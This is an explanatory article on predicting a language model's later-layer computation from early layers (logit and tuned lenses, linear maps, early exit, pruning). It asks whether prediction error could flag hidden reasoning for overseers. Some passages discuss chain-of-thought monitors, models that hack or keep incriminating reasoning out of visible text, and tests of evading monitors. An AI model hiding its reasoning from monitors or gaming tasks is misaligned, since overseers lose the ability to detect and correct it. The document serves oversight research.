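# Predicting a language model's later computation from its earlier layers, and whether unpredictability reveals hidden reasoning

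## What is being predicted, and what would count as hidden reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all of the leading models are transformers, which compute these probabilities in a stack of layers; OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96. Researchers have found that a calculation that takes much less compute can often predict what the later layers will produce from the output of an early layer. One hypothesis is that when the prediction is bad, the model is doing some reasoning, such as planning or weighing options, that leaves no trace in the text it writes. If so, the people who oversee AI systems could treat a large prediction error as a warning.

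### From text to probabilities

The model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every position in the text then has a vector of its own, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream, and most later work follows their description. Slightly adapted from the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the rule for layer l at position t is

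h_l(t) = h_(l−1)(t) + a_l(t) + m_l(t)

where h_l(t) is the hidden state at that position after that layer, a_l(t) is what the layer's attention part adds, and m_l(t) is what its feed-forward part adds. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Applying the rule over and over gives the state after the last layer, L, as the token's original vector plus every update along the way:

h_L(t) = h_0(t) + [a_1(t) + m_1(t)] + … + [a_L(t) + m_L(t)]

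Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

The feed-forward part applies the same small two-layer network to each position separately (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*), so only attention carries information between positions. At every position, an attention head computes three vectors from the current state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position t with the keys at t and all earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. It then multiplies that average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at t. A mask blocks later positions, so information travels only from earlier text to later text. Each layer runs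 many such heads in parallel.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the read-out converts h_L(t) into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, which applies the read-out directly to the original token vector, can at best reproduce the statistics of word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any prediction that uses more context has to come from the layers.

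### Three targets, and how to score a guess

A predictor is any function (a linear map, a small network, an extra output head) that uses an early state h_l(t) to predict something the model has not yet computed, with less compute than the model would need.

The predictor may estimate a later state at the same position. The unknown part is then the sum of the updates from the layers in between. Because the stream is a running total, copying h_l(t) unchanged is itself a prediction, and sometimes a reasonable one, since Dar and colleagues cite earlier observations that the last layers often barely change the stream. A more complex predictor's score therefore means little unless it beats the score from copying.

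A predictor may instead guess the state at a position several tokens later. This is harder in a different way, because the tokens in between do not exist yet and the software usually samples them at random. Or it may guess the final output distribution at the current position, as "lenses" do by applying a read-out to a middle layer. The predicted state can then be wrong as long as it gives the right probabilities.

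The usual scores for predicted states are variance explained and cosine similarity. Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the average squared distance between the predicted and true states to the average squared distance between the true states and their mean. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the predicted and true states and ignores their lengths. It can overstate a predictor's accuracy, because hidden states that share a large common component point in roughly the same direction whatever the text.

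The usual score for a predicted output distribution is KL divergence. If the model gives token i the probability p_i and the predictor gives it q_i, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p_i × log(p_i / q_i). It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the model puts 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, and the predictor puts 0.5 on each, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

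The same prediction can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. A small error in the state may swap the two most probable tokens, which barely changes variance explained but raises KL divergence. Conversely, a predictor can miss information in the state without raising KL divergence at position t, even though attention may use that information at position t + 50. Elhage and colleagues found that the token vectors and the read-out mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for such information.

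All of this differs from next-token loss, which measures how little probability the model gave the actual text. The model's computation can be easy to predict even when the text is hard to predict. After "My favourite colour is", for example, the model should spread its probability over many possible next words, but a predictor might reproduce that distribution exactly from an early layer.

### Why a prediction fails

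In a trained transformer, the layers after l compute a fixed function of the states at layer l. Running those layers on the states for position t and all earlier positions predicts the rest of the pass at t perfectly. So when a predictor errs, it either lacked information or was too weak to do the computation.

The missing information is mostly what attention will bring in from other positions. Suppose a contract names the seller on its first page, and four pages later the model is about to write that name again. If the attention head that copies the name is in layer 20, a predictor that sees only the current position at layer 10 may lack the information to predict it. The error will then be large, even though the model only looked up a name. Predictions about later positions also lack the tokens that haven't been sampled yet.

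A predictor can also fail because it is too weak, even when it has all the relevant information. A linear map, for example, can rotate and stretch a vector, but it cannot reproduce a feed-forward network that responds to one combination of inputs and ignores another.

With squared error the two parts separate exactly. Let X be what the predictor sees, Y the later state, f(X) the guess, and E[Y|X] the best guess that anyone could make from X with unlimited computation. Then

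average of |Y − f(X)|² = average of |Y − E[Y|X]|² + average of |E[Y|X] − f(X)|²

The first term on the right is error due to information missing from X, which no predictor using only X can remove. It falls to zero when X contains the states at the current position and all earlier ones. The second term is error due to the predictor's own limitations. In practice nobody knows E[Y|X], so experimenters have to estimate the terms indirectly. They can give the predictor access to other positions, or replace the linear map with a deeper network, and measure how far the error falls.

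*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory. Its opening example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an observer who cannot break the code cannot use that information. The theory therefore starts by fixing a set V of predictors that the observer may use. The uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average loss, −log f[x](y), that any predictor f in V achieves, and the usable information is how much that uncertainty falls when the observer sees X. This equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the proportion of variance explained multiplied by the total variance of Y if V contains only linear maps with fixed Gaussian noise.

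Enlarging the predictor family V can never increase the uncertainty, so a claim that some state is "hard to predict" is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor. Computation can also create usable information, as decryption does, although it cannot create information under Shannon's measure. A layer may therefore add no information beyond what the states below it contain, yet make some of that information usable by a linear map for the first time. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations, which can hold much information but little usable information when the encoding is highly nonlinear.

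Prediction error can also come from too little training data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between usable information estimated from a sample and its true value. For typical sets of predictors, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but it is looser for richer sets, so a deep predictor that does badly may just need more examples.

### What counts as hidden reasoning

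Hidden reasoning here means multi-step computation that affects the output but does not appear in the text the model writes. This excludes single lookups, such as copying the seller's name. It also excludes computation that does not affect the output, however elaborate, and any working that the model writes out.

Most hidden reasoning would be harmless. For example, a model that immediately answers "1797" when asked for the birth year of the author of *Frankenstein* may have identified Mary Shelley and then recalled her birth year, all within its layers, or it may have memorised the year together with the book. Much of the difficulty with this subject is that the answer looks the same either way.

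The forum post *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* uses a wider definition, under which an AI performs hidden cognition if it solves a task on the way to an output and an overseer could not detect this from inputs and outputs alone. The post acknowledges that this covers ordinary attention heads as well as a system secretly planning a catastrophe. That is too wide to be useful for flagging dangerous reasoning, so the narrower definition requires several steps.

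One commenter on the post proposed training a model on the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit), then training it to refuse such problems, and checking whether a linear probe could still recover the solution from its activations. If it could, the commenter argued, the model must still be solving the problem, because the problem is too hard for a linear map to solve. Another replied that the probe may only have found something that correlates with the answer. Both points seem right. Success by a weak predictor, such as a linear probe, is decent evidence that the model had already done most of the computation, but a strong predictor may have done the computation itself.

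### Why overseers care

Many models now write a chain of thought, or reasoning in plain text, before they answer, and developers run automated monitors over it. These monitors catch some misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites models that wrote "Let's hack" while misbehaving, and in the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed monitors given only the models' actions.

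Korbak and colleagues attribute part of the method's strength to the model's architecture. Within the layers, information moves up the stack and from earlier positions to later ones, never down. Layer 60's output can reach layer 5 only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to the first layer. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the visible reasoning may look benign while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and that some harmful acts may not take much reasoning.

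*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the elementary operations on the longest path through a model's computation that avoids every human-readable point, such as a written token. Adding n numbers in pairs takes only about log₂ n rounds, so wide layers add little depth and the number of layers matters most. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. Experiments are needed to find out how much of that depth models use for reasoning.

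Some newer designs loosen the limit. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that feeds the top-layer state at one position back into the input at the next, so information can pass between positions without going through attention or text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) explains that the total depth in such designs is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of unwritten steps. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, September 2026) covers fears that GPT-6 Astra was a step in this direction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

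OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned overall. But the company concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, and they expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. A signal taken from a model's layers would help with monitoring if it proved reliable.

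### The hypothesis as three links

For prediction error to be that signal, three things must hold, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A natural way to test whether hidden reasoning raises prediction error is to keep the text nearly constant, vary whether the model has to work something out without writing it down, and check whether the error rises. The error might not rise even when the model is reasoning. The model may finish its reasoning before the layer where the predictor starts, so the predictor can simply read off the result. The predictor may also have learned a shortcut to the result from many similar cases in training. Or the updates that carry the reasoning may be too small to register in the score.

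The hypothesis also requires that little besides reasoning raises the prediction error. The copied name in the contract is a counterexample for any predictor that sees only one position, and rare words or a sudden change of language might be others. A stronger predictor that sees more positions would make fewer of these errors, but it would also get better at reproducing the reasoning. A full copy of the remaining layers would have no error, however much the model deliberates. The hypothesis therefore needs a predictor that is good at everything except reasoning, and the theory doesn't guarantee that one exists.

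**The difference is large enough to act on.** A real gap in average error between two sets of a thousand prompts can still be useless for judging a single response, especially when the reasoning being looked for is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 involves worrying hidden reasoning, and an error threshold catches 90% of those while also flagging 1% of the rest. In a million responses, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when it is easy to draw a fresh response from the model. It would be much less useful if an expert had to spend an hour on each flag.

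## Reading the answer from a middle layer and stopping there

The cheapest predictor needs no training, because it applies the model's own read-out to a middle state. That is possible because every state in the stack has the same number of dimensions. A blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT* (2020), introduced this trick as the logit lens. ("Logits" are the scores that the softmax converts into probabilities.)

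### The logit lens

Write W for the read-out matrix and norm for the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The model computes

output = softmax( W · norm( h_l + all updates after layer l ) )

and the logit lens leaves out the updates:

logit lens = softmax( W · norm( h_l ) )

Reading the answer from a middle layer amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. It is the copying baseline from the previous section, scored on output probabilities instead of states.

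The assumption works surprisingly well on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense, later ones give words of roughly the right kind, and the layers after those give better guesses. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" at some layers before it settles on the correct "oregressive". In most of the cases nostalgebraist plotted, the model's eventual first choice already ranked near the top by the middle layers.

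One exception shows that a large late change can occur without hidden reasoning. The prompt states that people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter, then begins a second sentence that repeats the wording of the first. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranks that word low until the last few layers, even though the model is only copying it from the previous sentence.

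The logit lens works because real models mostly keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. They probably do so because each layer only adds to the residual stream and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, undo the rotations as needed, and compute exactly the same outputs. The logit lens would then return noise. A bad reading can therefore result from a change of coordinates, regardless of how much computation remains.

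In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) also found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. nostalgebraist had proposed keeping the model's last layer in the calculation as a fix for GPT-Neo, but this helped only partly.

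Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the logit lens systematically favours some words. They averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text, did the same for the final layer, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens whose errors cancelled out would score close to zero. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This bias, which comes from reading a state in the wrong coordinates, is far larger than the difference between the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, which is only 0.0068 bits by the same measure.

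### The tuned lens

The repair that Belrose and colleagues proposed is to learn the coordinates. For each layer l, their tuned lens first passes the state through an affine map, meaning a matrix A_l followed by the addition of a constant vector b_l:

tuned lens = softmax( W · norm( A_l · h_l + b_l ) )

The constant approximates what the skipped layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for the rest of the mismatch. Representations may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next, according to the documentation for the paper's software, *Tuned Lens*.

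Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, leaving the language model unchanged, to minimise the average KL divergence from the final distribution to the lens's distribution. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the actual next word, training does not reward the lens for learning things about the text that the model has not learned. Each map starts as the identity, so the lens is initially a logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.6 million, compared with 80 million for a new read-out matrix. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new read-out for each layer took longer and often gave worse results.

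A small example shows what the training objective measures. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The final layer gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the lens at a middle layer gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The divergence is

0.90 × log(0.90/0.50) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.30) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.20)
= 0.529 − 0.090 − 0.069 ≈ 0.37 nats

Over many tokens drawn from the final layer's distribution, the middle layer's average loss would be 0.76 nats and the final layer's 0.39, a difference of 0.37. If the tokens were drawn from the middle layer's distribution instead, the final layer's average loss would be 0.52 nats higher than the middle layer's.

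The divergence of 0.37 nats does not show whether stopping at the middle layer would change the answer. Here the answer would stay the same if the software always picks the most probable token, because both distributions favour the first token. But if the final probabilities were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the lens gave 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, the choice would change even though the divergence would be only about 0.001 nats. The divergence also does not show why the later layers moved 0.40 of probability onto the first token, since either a simple lookup or a chain of inferences could produce that shift.

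Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. It had much less systematic bias than the logit lens. Its perplexity (the exponential of the next-token loss) was lower at every depth and varied less between independently trained copies of the same model. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of performance. Maps trained on the LLaMA 13B base model also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. On general web text, their divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of maps trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of assistant conversations it was not significantly higher. This makes it easier to monitor a model through repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to detect prompts containing injected instructions, which a later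 section covers.

The tuned lens also works on models without attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, which carry a compressed memory from one token to the next. They again found lower perplexity than with the logit lens at each layer.

Answers may appear late partly because layers use different coordinates. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, with short prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The lens read no correct answers in layers 0 to 15, and accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A tuned lens, which adjusts for each layer's coordinates, moved that rise only two to five layers earlier. A small nonlinear network reached 91% accuracy on the sequence prompts at layer 5.

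Billa takes the difference as evidence that the answers are present early in a nonlinear form, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The network trained on the correct answers, not on the model's outputs, and it became more accurate than the model. It scored 100% on geography prompts and 95% on sequences, while the model scored 60% and 78%, so some of the network's correct answers must have come from its own training.

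### Linear maps from one layer to another

The tuned lens is trained to match output probabilities, but a map can also be fitted to match the later state itself. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) took 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, picked a random position in each, and recorded the state h_l there at every layer l. For each pair of layers l and m, with m the later, they fitted the matrix A that minimises the sum of squared errors |A · h_l − h_m|². This is ordinary linear regression between two states at the same position.

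Yom Din and colleagues tested the fitted maps on GPT-2 and on BERT, an older model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. Throughout both models, the maps explained more of the variance than copying the state did, and between most layers of BERT, copying failed completely. The researchers then applied the read-out to the predicted final state and checked where its top token fell in the model's own ranking on 3,000 further sentences. From early layers of GPT-2, that token was the model's first choice 28% to 45% of the time and among its top ten 62% to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44 of 48, the fitted map's token was the model's first choice more often than copying's was, by over 20 percentage points.

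So a single matrix that is not given the rest of the text correctly predicts the model's top token in roughly a third of cases, with most of the network still to run. Many of these cases are presumably easy, such as the second half of a common word. Besides missing context and the limits of a linear map, the small sample may explain some of the errors, since 9,000 examples are not many for estimating 1,600 coefficients per output dimension.

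Yom Din and colleagues also replaced individual parts of each layer with linear maps, and found that replacing attention reduced accuracy least. This is surprising because only attention brings in information from other positions. Perhaps at most positions attention adds little that couldn't be predicted from the current state. But an average over random Wikipedia positions can hide very large errors at the few positions where the model has to retrieve information from elsewhere in the text, which are the ones that would set off a warning.

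The maps can also be much smaller. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) describes a version that compresses the state to 1% of its dimensions and then expands it again. For a state with 1,600 dimensions, that means compressing to 16, and the map has about 51,000 parameters instead of 2.6 million.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) showed that for any one input, a linear system can reproduce a model's next-token computation almost exactly, for models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. This doesn't conflict with the results above, because the linear system is different for every input, and finding it requires running the whole model on that input first. It therefore saves no computation and predicts nothing in advance. The regression maps make errors because they are fixed before the new text arrives.

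### How a trained lens can hide the working

A tuned lens shows what the model is going to output, which can differ from what the model is computing. The clearest evidence for this is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One of their prompts requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The logit lens returns meaningless fragments below layer 58, but in the upper layers it shows "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" also appears in its list at some layers, but ranks below predictions of the output.

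Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of word is coming, and from then on outputs the most likely word of that kind. If so, the lens can be right about "red" before the model has computed the answer, because red is a good guess for a colour. Its error would stay low while the model carried out the kind of unwritten inference that an overseer wants to know about.

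For a more systematic test, they assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to use a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens placed the concept among its top tokens at any layer. The tuned lens did worst overall, behind even the logit lens. It recovered almost none of the concepts in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

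Their own method, the Jacobian lens, performed best. It also applies one matrix per layer, but calculates the matrix from how a small change in the middle state would alter the last-layer states at the same and all later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts, rather than fitting it to the output. The ranking reverses for next-token prediction, where the tuned lens is best at every depth and the Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens through most of the network.

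Gurnee and colleagues had an interest in their own method, the Jacobian lens, doing well, and it may not suit every model. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that on GPT-2, even after tuning, the median rank the method gave to the target words was roughly a hundred times worse than the logit lens's. GPT-2 is much smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so this failure is weak evidence about large models. The logit lens, which is untrained, also found intermediate steps that the tuned lens missed, so the point about the tuned lens doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens.

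The comparison also showed that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the matrix part of the tuned lens hardly differed from the identity. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every text. At those depths, the tuned lens had mostly learned which tokens are common. A fair test of a lens's prediction error therefore compares it with a fixed guess based on token frequencies, as well as with the logit lens.

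More generally, Barez and colleagues caution that both lenses are correlational. They show that a token can be recovered from a state, but not whether the model uses that information. Belrose and colleagues checked this for the tuned lens by erasing the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's predictions. Those directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output. This is good evidence that the lens relies on real features of the computation, but it doesn't mean that the lens shows the steps in between.

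### Stopping early

If a middle layer already has the answer, running the remaining layers wastes time and electricity. Early exit tries to save both by stopping at that layer, and its results give a practical measure of how predictable the later layers are.

Software that stops early never computes the final distribution, so it needs a rule to estimate whether its guess is good enough. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, such as stopping once the top token's probability passes 0.8. In the three-token example above, the middle layer gives its top token 0.50, so the software would continue unnecessarily under this rule. Another rule is to stop once several layers in a row have the same top token. A third uses a small classifier, trained on past runs, to estimate from the state whether stopping would change the output.

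Exiting early in a transformer can also affect later tokens. If a token exits at layer 10, layers 11 and up never compute the keys and values for its position, which later tokens need if they go deeper. The software has to either run the missing layers or approximate their keys and values, for instance by passing the exit state upward unchanged. This approximation can make the following text worse even when the early prediction for the current token was correct.

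Before 2025, systems such as EE-LLM and LayerSkip improved poor middle-layer guesses by training the model with extra output heads or with an objective that rewards early layers for good predictions. Their developers reported useful savings, mostly on models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. Yom Din and colleagues found that reading GPT-2's states through their regression maps, instead of directly, saved a further 7.9% of its layers at 95% accuracy.

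Early exit saves much less computation in newer models, at least without special training. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave early exit an unrealistic advantage by letting it use the final layer's scores. Their software ran every layer, applied the logit lens to each, and took the token from the first layer whose scores had a high enough cosine similarity to the final ones. They set the threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing no more than about five percentage points of accuracy. They tested 100 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

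| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2 7B (2024) | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, 0.18% is about one skipped layer for every 17 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is the clear exception, and its scores also resemble the final ones from the early layers on. The Qwen2 row deserves little weight because the full model got only 24% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give.

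Wei and colleagues call these figures an upper bound, which seems too strong. Their rule requires the whole list of scores to look similar, but stopping early does no harm as long as the top token is right. A rule that exited at the first layer with the correct top token would skip at least as many layers and lose no accuracy. They also used the raw logit lens, which can misread earlier layers because their coordinates may differ from the last layer's. The table does show that the raw read-out of most recent models is of little use until very near the last layer.

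To look for causes, Wei and colleagues also examined published snapshots of Pythia-12B from throughout its training, and found that its middle layers grew less like the last layer as training went on. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning delayed the match with the last layer further. Larger models within a family generally had more potential for early exit. The researchers also conclude that ordinary dense models suit early exit better than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. But that conclusion rests largely on one comparison, and the best performer of all, GPT-OSS-20B, is a mixture-of-experts model.

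Training a model for early exit helps. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines layers skipped with similarity to the final layer, ordinary Llama 3 8B scores 0.46 and the LayerSkip version, which was trained for early exit, scores 0.54.

### Drafting cheaply and checking in full

An early exit that goes wrong puts a wrong token in the text. Speculative decoding, which researchers introduced in 2022 and 2023, avoids this by having the full model check the early predictions. A small model, or the early layers of the large one, drafts several tokens in a row. Because the draft supplies the earlier tokens that each position depends on, the full model can then process all of them in a single pass, which takes little longer than processing one. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the full model would not have chosen, replaces that one with the full model's choice, and starts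 a new draft. The output is the same as without the draft, so a bad prediction only wastes time. The rejected tokens also provide a record of prediction errors.

When the draft comes from the model's own early layers, someone has to choose how many layers to use. Yang, Sun and Xia (2026), in *Depth Exploration for LLM Decoding*, worked out how much is lost when that choice is wrong. They define a token's earliest available depth as the first layer from which the top token matches the final choice and keeps matching at every later layer, which excludes early matches that occur by chance.

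In their example, a 20-layer model processes a token that is ready at layer 8. If the draft exits at layer 15, it wastes 7 layers but still uses fewer than a full pass. If it exits at layer 4, the guess is wrong, so the software runs the full 20 layers in addition to those 4 and discards any later tokens drafted on top of the mistake. With two such tokens, each also drafted at layer 4, the total is 20 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 32 layers, compared with 20 without the shortcut. By this accounting, an exit at layer 4 that risks two later drafts saves computation on average only if it succeeds more than 43% of the time.

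So exiting too early is usually the worse mistake, and it pushes designers towards cautious exits that save little. Depth Exploration Decoding, or DEX, avoids having to choose. It divides the layers into stages, puts each stage on its own GPU, and takes a guess at the end of every stage. With four stages of five layers, it works like this:

1. The first GPU runs layers 1 to 5 and guesses the next token, say "the". It immediately starts on the following position as if "the" were correct. Meanwhile the second GPU carries the original state on through layers 6 to 10.
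2. The second GPU guesses "Paris", and the first GPU starts another branch that assumes "Paris". The original state moves on to layers 11 to 15, and then to layers 16 to 20.
3. Layer 20 gives the model's real choice, "Paris". The software adds it to the text, keeps the branch that assumed it, and discards the branches that assumed anything else.

By that time the "Paris" branch has been through two of its four stages, so the next token needs only two more. Each token therefore effectively takes 10 layers. Waiting until layer 10 wastes 2 layers for the token that was ready at layer 8, and with this spacing the waste can never exceed 4. A bad guess at layer 5 causes no delay, because the guess at layer 10 replaces it. The output cannot change, because every token that enters the text comes from the last layer, working on text that the last layer has already confirmed.

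DEX needs a lot of hardware to do this. Every guess starts a new branch, so four stages can produce up to 15 pieces of work per cycle, and eight stages up to 255. The speed-up cannot be much greater than the number of stages, and each stage needs its own GPU. On models with LayerSkip training, DEX was faster than three methods that choose a single exit, on mathematics, coding and summarisation. It was also faster than the leading draft-model methods on Qwen3-32B. But the comparison with drafting methods partly reflects differences in equipment, because the rival methods ran on three or four GPUs, while DEX's best results on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 used eight. Yang and colleagues describe DEX only as competitive with PEARL, a strong parallel drafting method, when both use the same number of GPUs on the Llama models.

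Their measurements of when tokens become ready matter more for the question of hidden reasoning than the speeds do. In the standard Llama 2 70B, most tokens were ready only near the last layer. In the LayerSkip version, many were ready much earlier on the same three sets of tasks, because training had changed how early the model's states took a form that the read-out could use.

To run DEX on standard models, Yang and colleagues froze the model's weights and added a small nonlinear network at the end of every stage except the last. They trained these adapters as Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens, by minimising the divergence from the model's final distribution. For Llama 2 70B with four stages, the adapters had about 805 million parameters, 1.15% of the model, and training took 12.6 hours on four GPUs. Because such adapters can produce usable guesses from a frozen model's middle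 states, the depth at which a token becomes predictable depends partly on the read-out. A late exit under the raw read-out is therefore poor evidence that the model needed all those layers to determine the token.

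## What happens when layers are removed, skipped or swapped

Early exit drops every layer above the exit. Researchers also delete layers from the middle of the stack and keep the ones above. If they delete layers 11 to 15, layer 16 receives h_10 instead of h_15. In effect, this replaces the five layers with the copying baseline. The layers above may then correct the error or amplify it.

Most of this work, usually called layer pruning, aims to reduce the computation needed to run models. It is relevant to hidden reasoning because it measures how much removing layers damages the output. When a predictor misses part of what the later layers compute, deleting those layers shows whether that part mattered to the output, which the prediction error alone can't show.

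### A score for how much a layer changes

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score called block influence. For layer l it is

BI_l = 1 − average of [ h_(l−1) · h_l / ( |h_(l−1)| × |h_l| ) ]

where the average runs over the tokens in a sample of text. This is one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output. A layer that leaves the direction of the state unchanged scores 0.

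A layer with a low score can still affect the output. Suppose the state is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 2), which is at right angles to the state and 0.2 times as long. The cosine similarity between the old state and the new one, (10, 2), is about 0.98, so the block influence is about 0.02. Suppose also that the read-out scores token A by the first coordinate alone, and token B by 0.9 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. Before the layer, A leads by 10 to 9. After it, B leads by 10.2 to 10. The layer has changed the chosen token, even though its low score makes it look like a good candidate for removal.

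Small updates also add up. Ten updates of that size, all at right angles to one another, give the whole block a score of about 0.15, and ten in the same direction give 0.55. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, found this accumulation in Gemma3-1B, where neighbouring states are nearly alike but distant ones are not. They also tested whether the accumulated change is useful by feeding it back into an earlier layer of a frozen model. In Gemma3-4B, feeding back the difference between the states at layers 9 and 18, which is what the intervening layers had added, lowered perplexity from 23.7 to 21.9. Feeding back the layer-9 state itself raised it slightly, to 23.9.

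### The first pruning results

Men and colleagues scored the layers of several models on a sample of books and deleted the lowest-scoring ones, at first without retraining. Removing 9 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.67. In a compressed copy of the same model, the same amount of pruning left MMLU accuracy at about 43% while perplexity rose from 8 to 41. Evidently, pruning can clearly worsen a model's ordinary predictions without much changing its multiple-choice score. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of the larger Llama 2 13B did less damage to its summaries, lowering their score from 23.5 to 17.6.

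Late layers were generally redundant, except for the last one. Deleting the last layer from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its attention part had almost no effect, while deleting only its feed-forward part caused most of the increase. Men and colleagues suggest that the last feed-forward network is effectively part of the read-out.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reported larger cuts the same month in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, using models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each block of n consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the states entering and leaving the block at the last token of each text. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, then "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on web text.

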